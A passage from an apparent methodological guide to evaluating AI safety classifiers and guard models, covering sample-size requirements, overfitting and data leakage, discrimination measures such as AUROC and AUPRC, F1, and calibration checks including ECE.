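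Riley, Ensor and colleagues argue in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that no single ratio of events to predictors can be right, because the required sample size also depends on the outcome's prevalence and on how well the predictors can explain it. Two of their worked examples need 8.75 and 25.5 events per predictor. The count has to include every candidate predictor, even those later dropped, so an evaluator who picked 12 features from 40 would count all 40 and have 1.5 harmful outputs per feature.

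Their method sets four requirements and takes the largest resulting sample. The sample must be big enough to estimate the prevalence precisely, to keep the average error in the predicted probabilities small, to limit the optimism in a measure of overall fit, and to keep the necessary shrinkage small. Shrinkage is a correction for overfitting. An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, and multiplying its weights by a factor *S* below 1 pulls them back towards the average. The usual target is an *S* of at least 0.9. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, write the formula for this requirement as:

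n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S))

Here *P* is the number of candidate predictors and *R*² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model is expected to explain, in a version called the Cox-Snell *R*². For yes-or-no outcomes this *R*² cannot reach 1. Its maximum depends on the prevalence and is 0.48 when 10% of cases are harmful. Researchers who have no better information can assume that the model will reach 15% of the maximum, which is 0.15 × 0.48 = 0.072. For the running example:

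n = 12 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.072 / 0.9)) = 12 / 0.00834 ≈ 1,440

The evaluator has 600 outputs but would need about 1,440, 144 of them harmful, to meet the shrinkage requirement. Fewer than 500 would satisfy each of the other three requirements, so the running example fails only this one. With all 12 features and 600 outputs, the formula gives an expected *S* of about 0.79.

If the evaluator cannot get more labels, they can use fewer features. Efthimiou and colleagues advise researchers with a fixed sample to calculate how many parameters it can support, then include the predictors they expect to matter most, up to that limit. Under the 15% assumption, 600 outputs support five features. The evaluator should choose them from prior knowledge of what harmful outputs look like, because choosing the five that best fit the data would reintroduce overfitting.

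The answer depends heavily on the assumed strength of the signal. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues tested the formula in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* (2024), using simulations with 12 predictors and a prevalence of 10%, the same values as in the running example.

| AUROC of the true model | Cases needed by the formula | Harmful cases per feature |
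|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4,120 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 1,390 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 640 | 5 |

The model needs fewer cases to learn strong signals because they are easier to separate from noise. The 15% assumption gives nearly the same answer as an AUROC of 0.75. If harmful outputs are as easy to recognise as the corrected AUROC of 0.87 suggests, 600 outputs would seem almost enough.

However, Pavlou and colleagues found that the formula underestimates the number of cases needed when the signal is strong. In their simulations, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 needed eight harmful cases per feature, which is 960 outputs for the running example. The running example is therefore too small under either assumption. In another example, with 24 predictors and an AUROC of 0.89, the formula gave 620 cases and simulation gave 1,310. Developers of safety classifiers may well expect AUROCs above 0.85, because blatant harm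 is often easy to detect. Even with the right sample size, about 12% of the simulated models were substantially overfitted, with a calibration slope below 0.8.

These formulas assume ordinary regression. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a simulation that works for any learning method. The researcher specifies a plausible true model, generates many artificial training sets of a given size, trains a model on each and measures how much worse it performs than the true model. In the paper's example, which predicts complications of pre-eclampsia, the true model had ten parameters and a c statistic of 0.76.

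| Training method | Average c statistic with 75 patients | Average c statistic with 456 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Random forest with deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting with deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The sample of 75 had about five events per parameter, like the running example, but a model in the running example should overfit less. The size of the smaller outcome group limits what a model can learn, and the running example has 60 cases in that group. In the sample of 75, 68% of patients had complications, so only about 24 did not.

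A ridge penalty shrinks the weights during fitting and is a common remedy for small samples. With 75 patients, it helped a little but was unreliable. The calibration slope, ideally 1, averaged 1.80 and ranged from 0.34 to 7.15 in the middle 95% of samples, so the penalty was far too weak in some samples and far too strong in others. The amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the same small dataset. Martin and colleagues recommend penalties for samples that already meet the minimum size, not as a substitute for reaching it.

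The two tree-based methods did worst, partly because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic regression and contained no complex patterns for trees to fit. Still, Riley and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which machine-learning methods needed more than ten times as many events per predictor as regression.

### Small classifiers, fine-tuned guards and prompted judges

All of these methods apply without change to a small classifier with a fixed list of features, for which 500 refits take seconds or minutes. But the list can be long, because some developers train a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations, which may supply thousands of numbers per output. With 1,000 such features and the 15% assumption, the formula would require about 120,000 labelled outputs. Developers with far fewer rely on strong penalties and would need the simulation approach to find out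 whether their sample is large enough.

Refitting takes much more computation for a fine-tuned language model. For a guard like the one from Choi and colleagues, a bootstrap would mean training a model with billions of parameters hundreds of times. Five-fold cross-validation would take five extra training runs, which some developers could manage. For most, a large held-out set is the practical choice.

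The standard bootstrap can also fail badly for models that memorise their training data, as large language models sometimes do. For example, a classifier might remember the label of every output it has seen and give every other output a score of 0.5. It has no skill on new outputs, so its true AUROC is 0.5, but its apparent AUROC is 1. In the bootstrap, each refitted version also has an AUROC of 1 on its own resample. When tested on the original data, it has already seen about 63% of the outputs. AUROC is based on pairs of outputs with different labels, and the classifier can misrank a pair only if it has seen neither output, which is the case for about 14% of pairs. It ranks half of those correctly by chance, so its AUROC on the original data is 0.93. The estimated optimism is therefore 0.07, and the "corrected" AUROC is 0.93. Cross-validation would correctly give 0.5, because it tests each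 model only on outputs that the model has not seen. Efthimiou and colleagues also mention the 0.632+ bootstrap, a modified version designed for heavily overfitted models.

A general language model used as a judge may not have been trained on the evaluator's labels. In that case, overfitting occurs when the evaluator uses those labels to choose the prompt, the threshold or the model. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 60 harmful outputs, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to catch about 89% of the harmful outputs on average. Real prompts for the same model share many errors, so the gap would be smaller, but the best prompt's measured sensitivity would still be too high. Meehan and colleagues describe a similar problem in psychiatry. For 64 of the 308 models they reviewed, researchers had compared several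 algorithms and kept the best performer.

The bootstrap can correct for the overfitting caused by choosing a prompt and threshold, with almost no extra computation. The judge's scores do not depend on the evaluator's labels, so the evaluator can run each prompt once on every output and save the scores. For each resample, a program picks the prompt and threshold that perform best on it, then tests them on the original outputs. The average drop in performance from the resamples to the original outputs estimates the optimism.

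This works only if a program can repeat the choice. Often a person reads the judge's mistakes, rewrites the prompt to fix them and tries again. Nobody can repeat that 500 times, so the evaluator needs a held-out set that the prompt's author has never read. Any labelled examples inside the prompt count as training data and should not appear in the held-out set.

### Leakage through near-duplicates and public benchmarks

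Internal validation gives a false result if information about the test cases leaks into training. With text, this can easily happen even when no output appears twice. The dataset of Mishra and colleagues, for example, has seven responses to each prompt. If an evaluator randomly assigned 70% of the responses to training and 30% to testing, over 99% of the test responses would share a prompt with at least one training response.

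Shared prompts matter because much about a response's label can be predicted from its prompt. Among prompts in that dataset that drew at least one harmful response, an average of about 43% of the responses were harmful. A classifier trained on some models' responses to a prompt can therefore predict the label of another response to it without using that response's content. A classifier that did this would do well on the test but much worse on new prompts.

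Keeping each prompt on one side of the split is not always enough. People who write jailbreaks often put many different requests into one template, such as a role-play scenario, and dataset builders use language models to produce paraphrases. The evaluator should group such near-duplicates into prompt families before any split:

1. Put outputs with the same prompt in one family, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
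2. Merge families whose prompts share a template or have very similar wording or meaning. Software can suggest the pairs, and a person should check a sample of them.
3. Assign whole families to training or testing. In cross-validation, keep each family in one group, and in the bootstrap, draw whole families instead of single outputs.

If the 60 harmful outputs come from 15 families, they contain less information than 60 unrelated ones, and the sample-size formula will underestimate how many are needed. Splitting the data by family still tests the classifier on the same general mix of outputs, whereas leaving out a whole source or category of harm tests whether it transfers to a new setting.

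Splitting the data by jailbreak family can make a classifier look worse than it will be in use, because attackers reuse popular jailbreaks and recognising them helps the classifier catch attacks. An evaluator who expects such reuse can report results for familiar and unfamiliar families separately.

Developers can also leak data if they copy the rare harmful cases to balance the classes before splitting the data, because the same output may end up in both the training and test parts. They should split first and copy only within the training part.

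A guard or judge model may have seen a public benchmark's prompts and labels in training, because they are on the internet. Splitting the benchmark does not fix this, and few developers publish their full training data, so the evaluator usually cannot check directly. The evaluator can instead write new cases of the same kinds and compare the results. Much worse results on the new cases suggest leakage, although the new cases might just be harder. Outputs collected after the classifier was finished are safer test cases, provided they are not near-copies of older ones.

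A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on it. One who tests 30 versions of a guard on the same benchmark and releases the best has overfitted to it, just as the evaluator who tried 20 prompts did. This can also happen with a private test set if the developer sees the score after every revision, so the evaluator should hold back some labelled families until the developer has chosen a final version.

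## Measuring whether harmful outputs score higher than harmless ones

Discrimination is how consistently a classifier scores harmful outputs above harmless ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless output in which the harmful output scores higher. An evaluator can calculate it by hand for a small set of outputs.

### AUROC and the ROC curve

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful outputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless outputs scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each harmful output with each harmless one makes 12 pairs. The harmful outputs at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all four harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the harmless output at 0.5. The classifier orders 11 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A tied pair would count as half a correct pair.

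The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The evaluator draws the curve by starting with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, then lowering it past one output's score at a time. Each of the three harmful outputs adds a third to the sensitivity, and each of the four harmless ones adds a quarter to the false alarm rate.

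| Threshold lowered to | Newly flagged output | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Harmful | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Harmful | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Harmless | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | Harmful | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | Harmless | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | Harmless | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 1 | 1 |

The curve is at 2/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and at 1 over the rest. The area under it is 1/6 + 3/4 = 11/12, the same as the share of pairs in which the harmful output scores higher. Random scores would give a diagonal line.

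The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the evaluator divides all seven scores by 100, the classifier still orders 11 pairs correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it no longer flags anything. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery at a threshold of 10%. If every estimate were divided by 100, no patient could reach that threshold, but the AUROC would still be 0.91. The size of the gap between two scores doesn't matter either, so a correctly ordered pair with risks of 0.19 and 0.17 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.2, as *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) notes. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of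 good calibration.

### The dispute over rare outcomes

Many machine-learning researchers distrust AUROC when positive cases are rare and prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The area under this curve, the AUPRC, is usually estimated as average precision. The evaluator sets the threshold at each harmful output's score in turn and averages the positive predictive values. In the example these are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92 (the match with the AUROC is a coincidence). If there were ten copies of each harmless output, the AUROC would still be 11/12. But catching the third harmful output would then produce ten false alarms, so the last value would fall to 3/13 and average precision to 0.74.

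Supporters of the AUPRC see that fall as the reason to use it. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier that found 500 of 1,000 positives with a false alarm rate of 16%. It produced 160 false positives when there were 1,000 negatives and 1,600 when there were 10,000, but its ROC curve was the same. A second simulated classifier had the same AUROC as the first, 0.8, but ranked more positives near the top, and only the AUPRC reflected the difference. They also tested gene-finding programs on data in which fewer than 1% of the candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, while one with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106. Some clinicians share this concern. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues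 (2015) argue that AUROC can mislead hospitals about alarms for deteriorating patients, because there are only about 0.02 such events per patient-day.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC measures separation between the two groups, and does so equally well at any prevalence. They would use a separate measure of usefulness to account for how much a false alarm matters. In their view, AUPRC mixes separation with usefulness, because leaving out true negatives is an unstated judgement about which results matter. In simulations reported in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), a classifier's AUROC stayed the same whether positives made up half the data or 1%. Its AUPRC changed greatly, and neither subtracting nor dividing by the prevalence corrected for this. Two guards' AUPRCs are therefore not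 comparable if they come from benchmarks with different shares of harmful outputs. *Resolving power* (2023) also notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when there are few positives.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the two measures differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most:

AUROC = 1 − mean(false alarm rate)

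AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × mean(false alarm rate / share of all outputs flagged)

Both AUROC and average precision can be calculated by setting the threshold at each harmful output's score in turn and taking a mean. For AUROC, it is the mean share of harmless outputs that score below the threshold. For average precision, it is the mean share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Few outputs are flagged at high thresholds, so dividing by the number flagged gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. Suppose four outputs are ranked, from highest score to lowest, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises the AUROC from 0.25 to 0.50. The top swap raises average precision from 0.50 to 0.75, but the bottom swap raises it only to 0.58.

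McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC where missed cases are the main worry, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC where false alarms cause serious problems. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data in general, 167 of them without a citation. They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. A developer who chose between versions of a guard by AUPRC might improve it mainly for the languages or topics where harmful outputs are most common.

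Partial AUROC, a third option, is the area under the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false alarm rate. Dividing it by the width of that part gives the average sensitivity there. Richardson and colleagues found that it distinguished classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair without depending on prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues reject it too, because the false alarm rate worth tolerating depends on the prevalence and on how many cases the model catches, so a fixed limit has no basis in decision theory.

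### Testing the measures at a 0.1% false alarm rate

An operator that screens a million outputs a day and has enough reviewers to check about 1,000 false alarms can accept a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Some guards already meet this limit on easy material. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false alarm rates of 0.04% and 0.01% on responses to benign prompts, most of which were mathematics, coding and science questions that are easy to tell from harmful ones.

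Three artificial classifiers show how each measure performs under this limit:

- Classifier A scores 60% of harmful outputs above every harmless one and scatters the rest at random among the harmless ones.
- Classifier B scores every harmful output below the top 20% of harmless ones and above the others.
- Classifier C scores every harmful output below the top 1% of harmless ones and above the others.

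| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC, enriched test set (20% harmful) | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, deployment (0.1% harmful) | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity at a 0.1% false alarm rate | 60% | 0% | 0% |

C has a nearly perfect AUROC but is useless to this operator, because it would raise ten times the permitted number of false alarms before catching any harmful output. AUROC also doesn't distinguish A from B. The AUPRC is highest for the right classifier at the deployment prevalence but for the wrong one on the enriched test set, where the top 1% of harmless outputs is only 8 outputs, compared with 200 harmful ones. An evaluator who prefers the AUPRC because harm is rare would therefore need to calculate it for the deployment prevalence.

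Partial AUROC works only if the evaluator chooses the right range. C has an average sensitivity of 90% and A only 62% at false alarm rates up to 10%, the range Richardson and colleagues used. At rates up to 0.1%, C averages 0% and A 60%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a compromise, the area between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the step from 1% to 10%. On that measure A scores 0.61 and C 0.50. The paper uses a range because sensitivity at a single false alarm rate can be noisy.

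In real classifiers, the gap between AUROC and the share of attacks caught at a low false alarm rate is less extreme but still large. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. Their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962, but none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at a 1% false alarm rate.

Van Calster and colleagues do not treat AUROC as a measure of usefulness. They say that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is worth using, and they recommend reporting a measure of usefulness beside it. Their objection to fixed limits on the false alarm rate is convincing when someone has picked 0.1% because it sounds strict, but it is weaker here because the limit comes from the number of reviewers. This operator should look first at sensitivity at a 0.1% false alarm rate, and use AUROC to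 compare ranking across test sets with different shares of harm. The enriched test set is too small to measure that sensitivity, because 0.1% of its 800 harmless outputs is less than one.

### Accuracy and F1

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The running example's classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, would be 98.0% accurate in deployment, so it would score lower than the program that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. But *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for spotting early cancer of the oesophagus, cautions that a model with good balanced accuracy can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms.

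The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, though *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. In the running example, F1 is 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 16 + 20) = 0.91. If the evaluator adds 8,000 harmless outputs to the test and the classifier flags none of them, its false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, but F1 stays at 0.91.

F1 also depends on which label the evaluator calls positive. If "harmless" is the positive label, the same 1,000 decisions give 2 × 784 / (2 × 784 + 20 + 16) = 0.98. Some researchers report the average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, which is the same whichever label is positive but still changes with prevalence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses macro-F1 to choose thresholds but also reports sensitivity at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are benign.

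Guards with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. In *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper, one guard scores within a point of the strongest competitor on all four F1 averages. On a separate test of false alarms, it flags 9.8% of cases, less than half the competitor's rate.

Van Calster and colleagues make a more basic criticism of F1. They call a measure proper if, on average, no set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviews 32 measures, and F1 is the only one that both fails this test and mixes statistical performance with usefulness instead of clearly measuring one of them. For example, ADNEX's estimates were too low for a new group of patients, and when the researchers corrected them, accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. More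 patients with malignant tumours now crossed the threshold, but so did more with benign ones. Doctors who use a 10% threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, whereas accuracy and F1 give equal weight to an unnecessary operation and a missed malignant tumour.

F1 needs only verdicts and gives one number for ranking guards on a shared benchmark. But anyone who can calculate it also has the counts needed to calculate sensitivity and the false alarm rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety service, reports both with confidence intervals, along with AUROC and the positive predictive value at three assumed prevalences.

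### Getting a score from a language model

Every curve described here needs a score for each output. For a language model, this is usually the probability of its verdict word. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, add the start of a structured answer to the prompt, stopping where the verdict belongs. They then take the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 1.

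Letting the model reason before its verdict can make this score worse at low false alarm rates, where it matters most. When Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier, reasoning raised its overall accuracy but lowered its sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, including those of harmless texts. In one case, a model without the fine-tuning raised its probability that a safe prompt was unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When many harmless texts score close to 1, no threshold can exclude them without also excluding most harmful ones. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning helped in a related task, detecting answers unsupported by their source documents.

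An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared stated confidence with word probabilities for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on nine safety datasets. The table gives the average sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
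| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

When the models answered without reasoning, thresholds on their stated confidence caught no harmful outputs at that limit on five of the nine datasets. The two scores ranked texts similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so the likely cause is that stated confidence takes only a few round values. If a judge gives its highest confidence, say 95, to 3% of harmless outputs, any threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 3%.

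Some services return only a verdict, which gives a single point on the ROC curve. In the running example, that point would be a sensitivity of 90% at a false alarm rate of 2%. Joining it to the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of (0.90 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.94, which is the balanced accuracy. This area is not comparable with an AUROC from a full set of scores, which would usually be higher for the same classifier.

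If the service's answers vary between runs, the evaluator can submit each output ten times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as a score. This score can take only 11 values, so many outputs will tie, and there may be no threshold with a false alarm rate near 0.1%. If the verdict never varies, the operator has to accept the false alarm rate the vendor has chosen.

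## Checking whether scores can be read as probabilities

A classifier with a very high AUROC can still be poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted probability equals the prevalence | Observed-to-expected ratio or calibration intercept |
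| Weak | Mean calibration holds, and the probabilities are on average neither too extreme nor too close together | Calibration slope, along with a check of mean calibration |
| Moderate | Of the cases with a predicted probability of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value | Calibration plot |
| Strong | Predictions match observed frequencies for every combination of predictor values | Separate plots for subgroups, as a partial check |

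### Mean and weak calibration

The simplest check compares the number of harmful outputs predicted with the number observed. If a classifier's scores on the 1,000 test outputs add up to 160, it predicts 160 harmful outputs. The raters found 200, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 200 / 160 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the scores are too low on average. This is likely when the test set is enriched with harmful outputs, as in the running example, where they were half as common in the training data. The evaluator should adjust for this change in prevalence before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

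The calibration intercept and slope come from the recalibration equation, a logistic regression with the classifier's score as its only input:

logit(probability of harm) = a + b × logit(score)

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The evaluator fits the equation to new labelled cases, and the fitted *b* is the calibration slope. To get the calibration intercept, the evaluator fixes *b* at 1 and fits only *a*. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

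A model can rank cases well but do badly on these measures. Researchers built ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. They later tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

| Measure | ADNEX | 95% confidence interval | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 1 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 | 1 |
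| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 | 1 |

ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk. The ratio of 1.23 implies that it predicted about 353 malignant tumours when there were 434. The intercept of 0.81 measures the same error in terms of odds. The odds of cancer were about 2.2 times (e^0.81) what ADNEX predicted, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% would have a real risk of about 20%. The interval for the slope includes 1, which suggests that the spread of the predictions was about right.

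A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. An overfitted classifier gives weight to chance differences in its training data, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 even though new outputs do not share those differences. For the running example, the sample-size formula gave an expected shrinkage factor of 0.79, which is also roughly the slope to expect on new data. Suppose the evaluator finds a slope of 0.79 with *a* = −0.46. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to a 78% probability of harm, a score of 0.10 to 10%, and a score of 0.01 to 1.6%.

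The calibration slope can also fall below 1 without overfitting, for instance if the harmful outputs in the new data are harder to recognise. The evaluator has to measure the slope on new cases or with the bootstrap, because an ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on its own training data, however badly it has overfitted. Its weights were chosen to fit those cases as closely as possible.

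### Calibration plots

To draw a calibration plot, the evaluator sorts the outputs by score, divides them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots the share of harmful outputs in each group against the group's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the scores are too low, as they were along almost the whole ADNEX curve. The plot can also reveal that a classifier overestimates in one range and underestimates in another, even if these errors cancel out and the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.

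Because the plot changes with how the cases are grouped, Van Calster and colleagues also fit a smooth curve through the individual cases. They consider a plot with confidence intervals the main tool for assessing calibration and call the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated. That test gives a p-value for whether the groups depart from the diagonal. It can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and detect miscalibration too slight to matter in a very large one.

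A standard calibration plot works poorly when harm is rare. In deployment, nearly all of a good safety classifier's scores are close to 0, so outputs with a 0.1% chance of harm appear in the same corner of the plot as outputs with a 5% chance. Using logarithmic axes separates the two groups.

Strong calibration is unattainable in practice, but subgroup plots can reveal some of the failures that a single plot hides. Suppose half of the outputs that score 0.30 are in English and half are in Thai, and that 10% of the English outputs and 50% of the Thai outputs are harmful. Overall, 30% are harmful, so the classifier looks calibrated, although the score is wrong for both languages. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate plots for women before and after menopause, and an evaluator could do the same for each language, topic or source model. Scores can also vary with wording. *Guarding the Meaning*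 (2025) found that guard models gave different scores to paraphrases of the same answer, and that small guards were the least consistent.

### A calibrated classifier with no skill

Suppose a program gives all 1,000 test outputs a score of 0.2, which is the prevalence of harmful outputs in the test set. It predicts 200 harmful outputs and there are 200, so its mean calibration is perfect. It is also moderately calibrated, because 20% of the outputs with a score of 0.2 are harmful. But it cannot separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, because they all have the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

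Some measures combine calibration with discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. A perfect classifier scores 0, and the program above scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. At the deployment prevalence of 0.1%, a program that always predicts the prevalence scores about 0.001, which is close to perfect even though it cannot tell harmful from harmless. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's Brier score to the program's, so the program gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

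### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually reduce a calibration plot to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher divides the cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed share − average prediction|

The result depends on the bins. In this hypothetical example, a classifier gives the 1,000 test outputs only four different scores.

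| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.10 |

With ten bins of equal width, each score has its own bin and the ECE is 0.06. With two bins, split at 0.5, the errors within each bin cancel and the ECE is 0. The lower bin has an average score of 0.10 and 10% harmful outputs, and the upper bin has an average score of 0.60 and 60% harmful outputs.

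Narrower bins reveal errors that wide bins hide, but when cases are few they also make chance variation look like error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 outputs a score of 0.5, the number of harmful ones usually won't be exactly 10, and the harmful proportion will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average through chance alone. ECE therefore tends to be too high in small samples.

When harm is rare, a program can have a very low ECE and still miss every harmful output. In deployment, where one output in 1,000 is harmful, a program that gives every output a score of 0 would have an ECE of only 0.001.

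Many guard papers also calculate ECE from the classifier's confidence in its verdict instead of from the probability of harm. If *p* is the probability of harm, the confidence is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. An output with *p* = 0.03 gets the verdict "harmless" with a confidence of 0.97. Comparing this confidence with the accuracy of the verdicts can hide errors in the probability of harm.

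Suppose a classifier gives 800 of the test outputs a score of 0.1, and 50 of them are harmful. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.9, and 150 of them are harmful. Its confidence is always 0.9, since a score of 0.1 means 0.9 confidence that the output is harmless. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 outputs correctly (750 + 150), so its ECE for confidence is 0. But its scores predict 260 harmful outputs when only 200 are harmful, and its ECE for the probability of harm is 0.06. An operator who wants to read a score as the chance of harm needs the second ECE.

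### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024, including the first three versions of Llama Guard, on 12 public datasets. When the guards classified responses, the average ECE for confidence ranged from 11.4% for the best guard, MD-Judge, to 28.0% for the worst. Most guards were overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%.

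Jailbreaks made the guards' classifications of prompts much less reliable. The ECE was 35% to 69% for prompts containing jailbreaks and 12% to 31% for the responses to them. Calibration also seemed to depend on which model produced the response. For Llama Guard 3, the ECE ranged from 17% to 37% across ten models. But Liu and colleagues had only 33 to 69 responses from each model and used 15 bins, so some of that spread is probably due to chance.

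One reason for poor calibration is that guards' scores partly reflect the prompt when they should reflect the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which cannot be harmful. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave this blank response a 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests general language models and guards on the same benchmark. The items come from seven existing safety datasets, about 200 from each, and roughly half are harmful. Each model must either flag an item or leave it alone. The main comparison covers six open-weight general models and four guards, all from 2023 or 2024.

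Two of the general models made opposite kinds of error. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama's ECE for confidence was 0.368 and OLMo's was 0.127. OLMo was almost the best calibrated of the six general models by this measure, so a developer choosing by ECE could pick the model that missed the most harmful items.

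The four guards had ECEs between 0.076 and 0.178, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general models, and they raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama 3.1 flagged nearly everything, so its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These figures describe the direction of the errors more than calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would do badly on them, because it would be wrong about every harmful output it scored 0.2.

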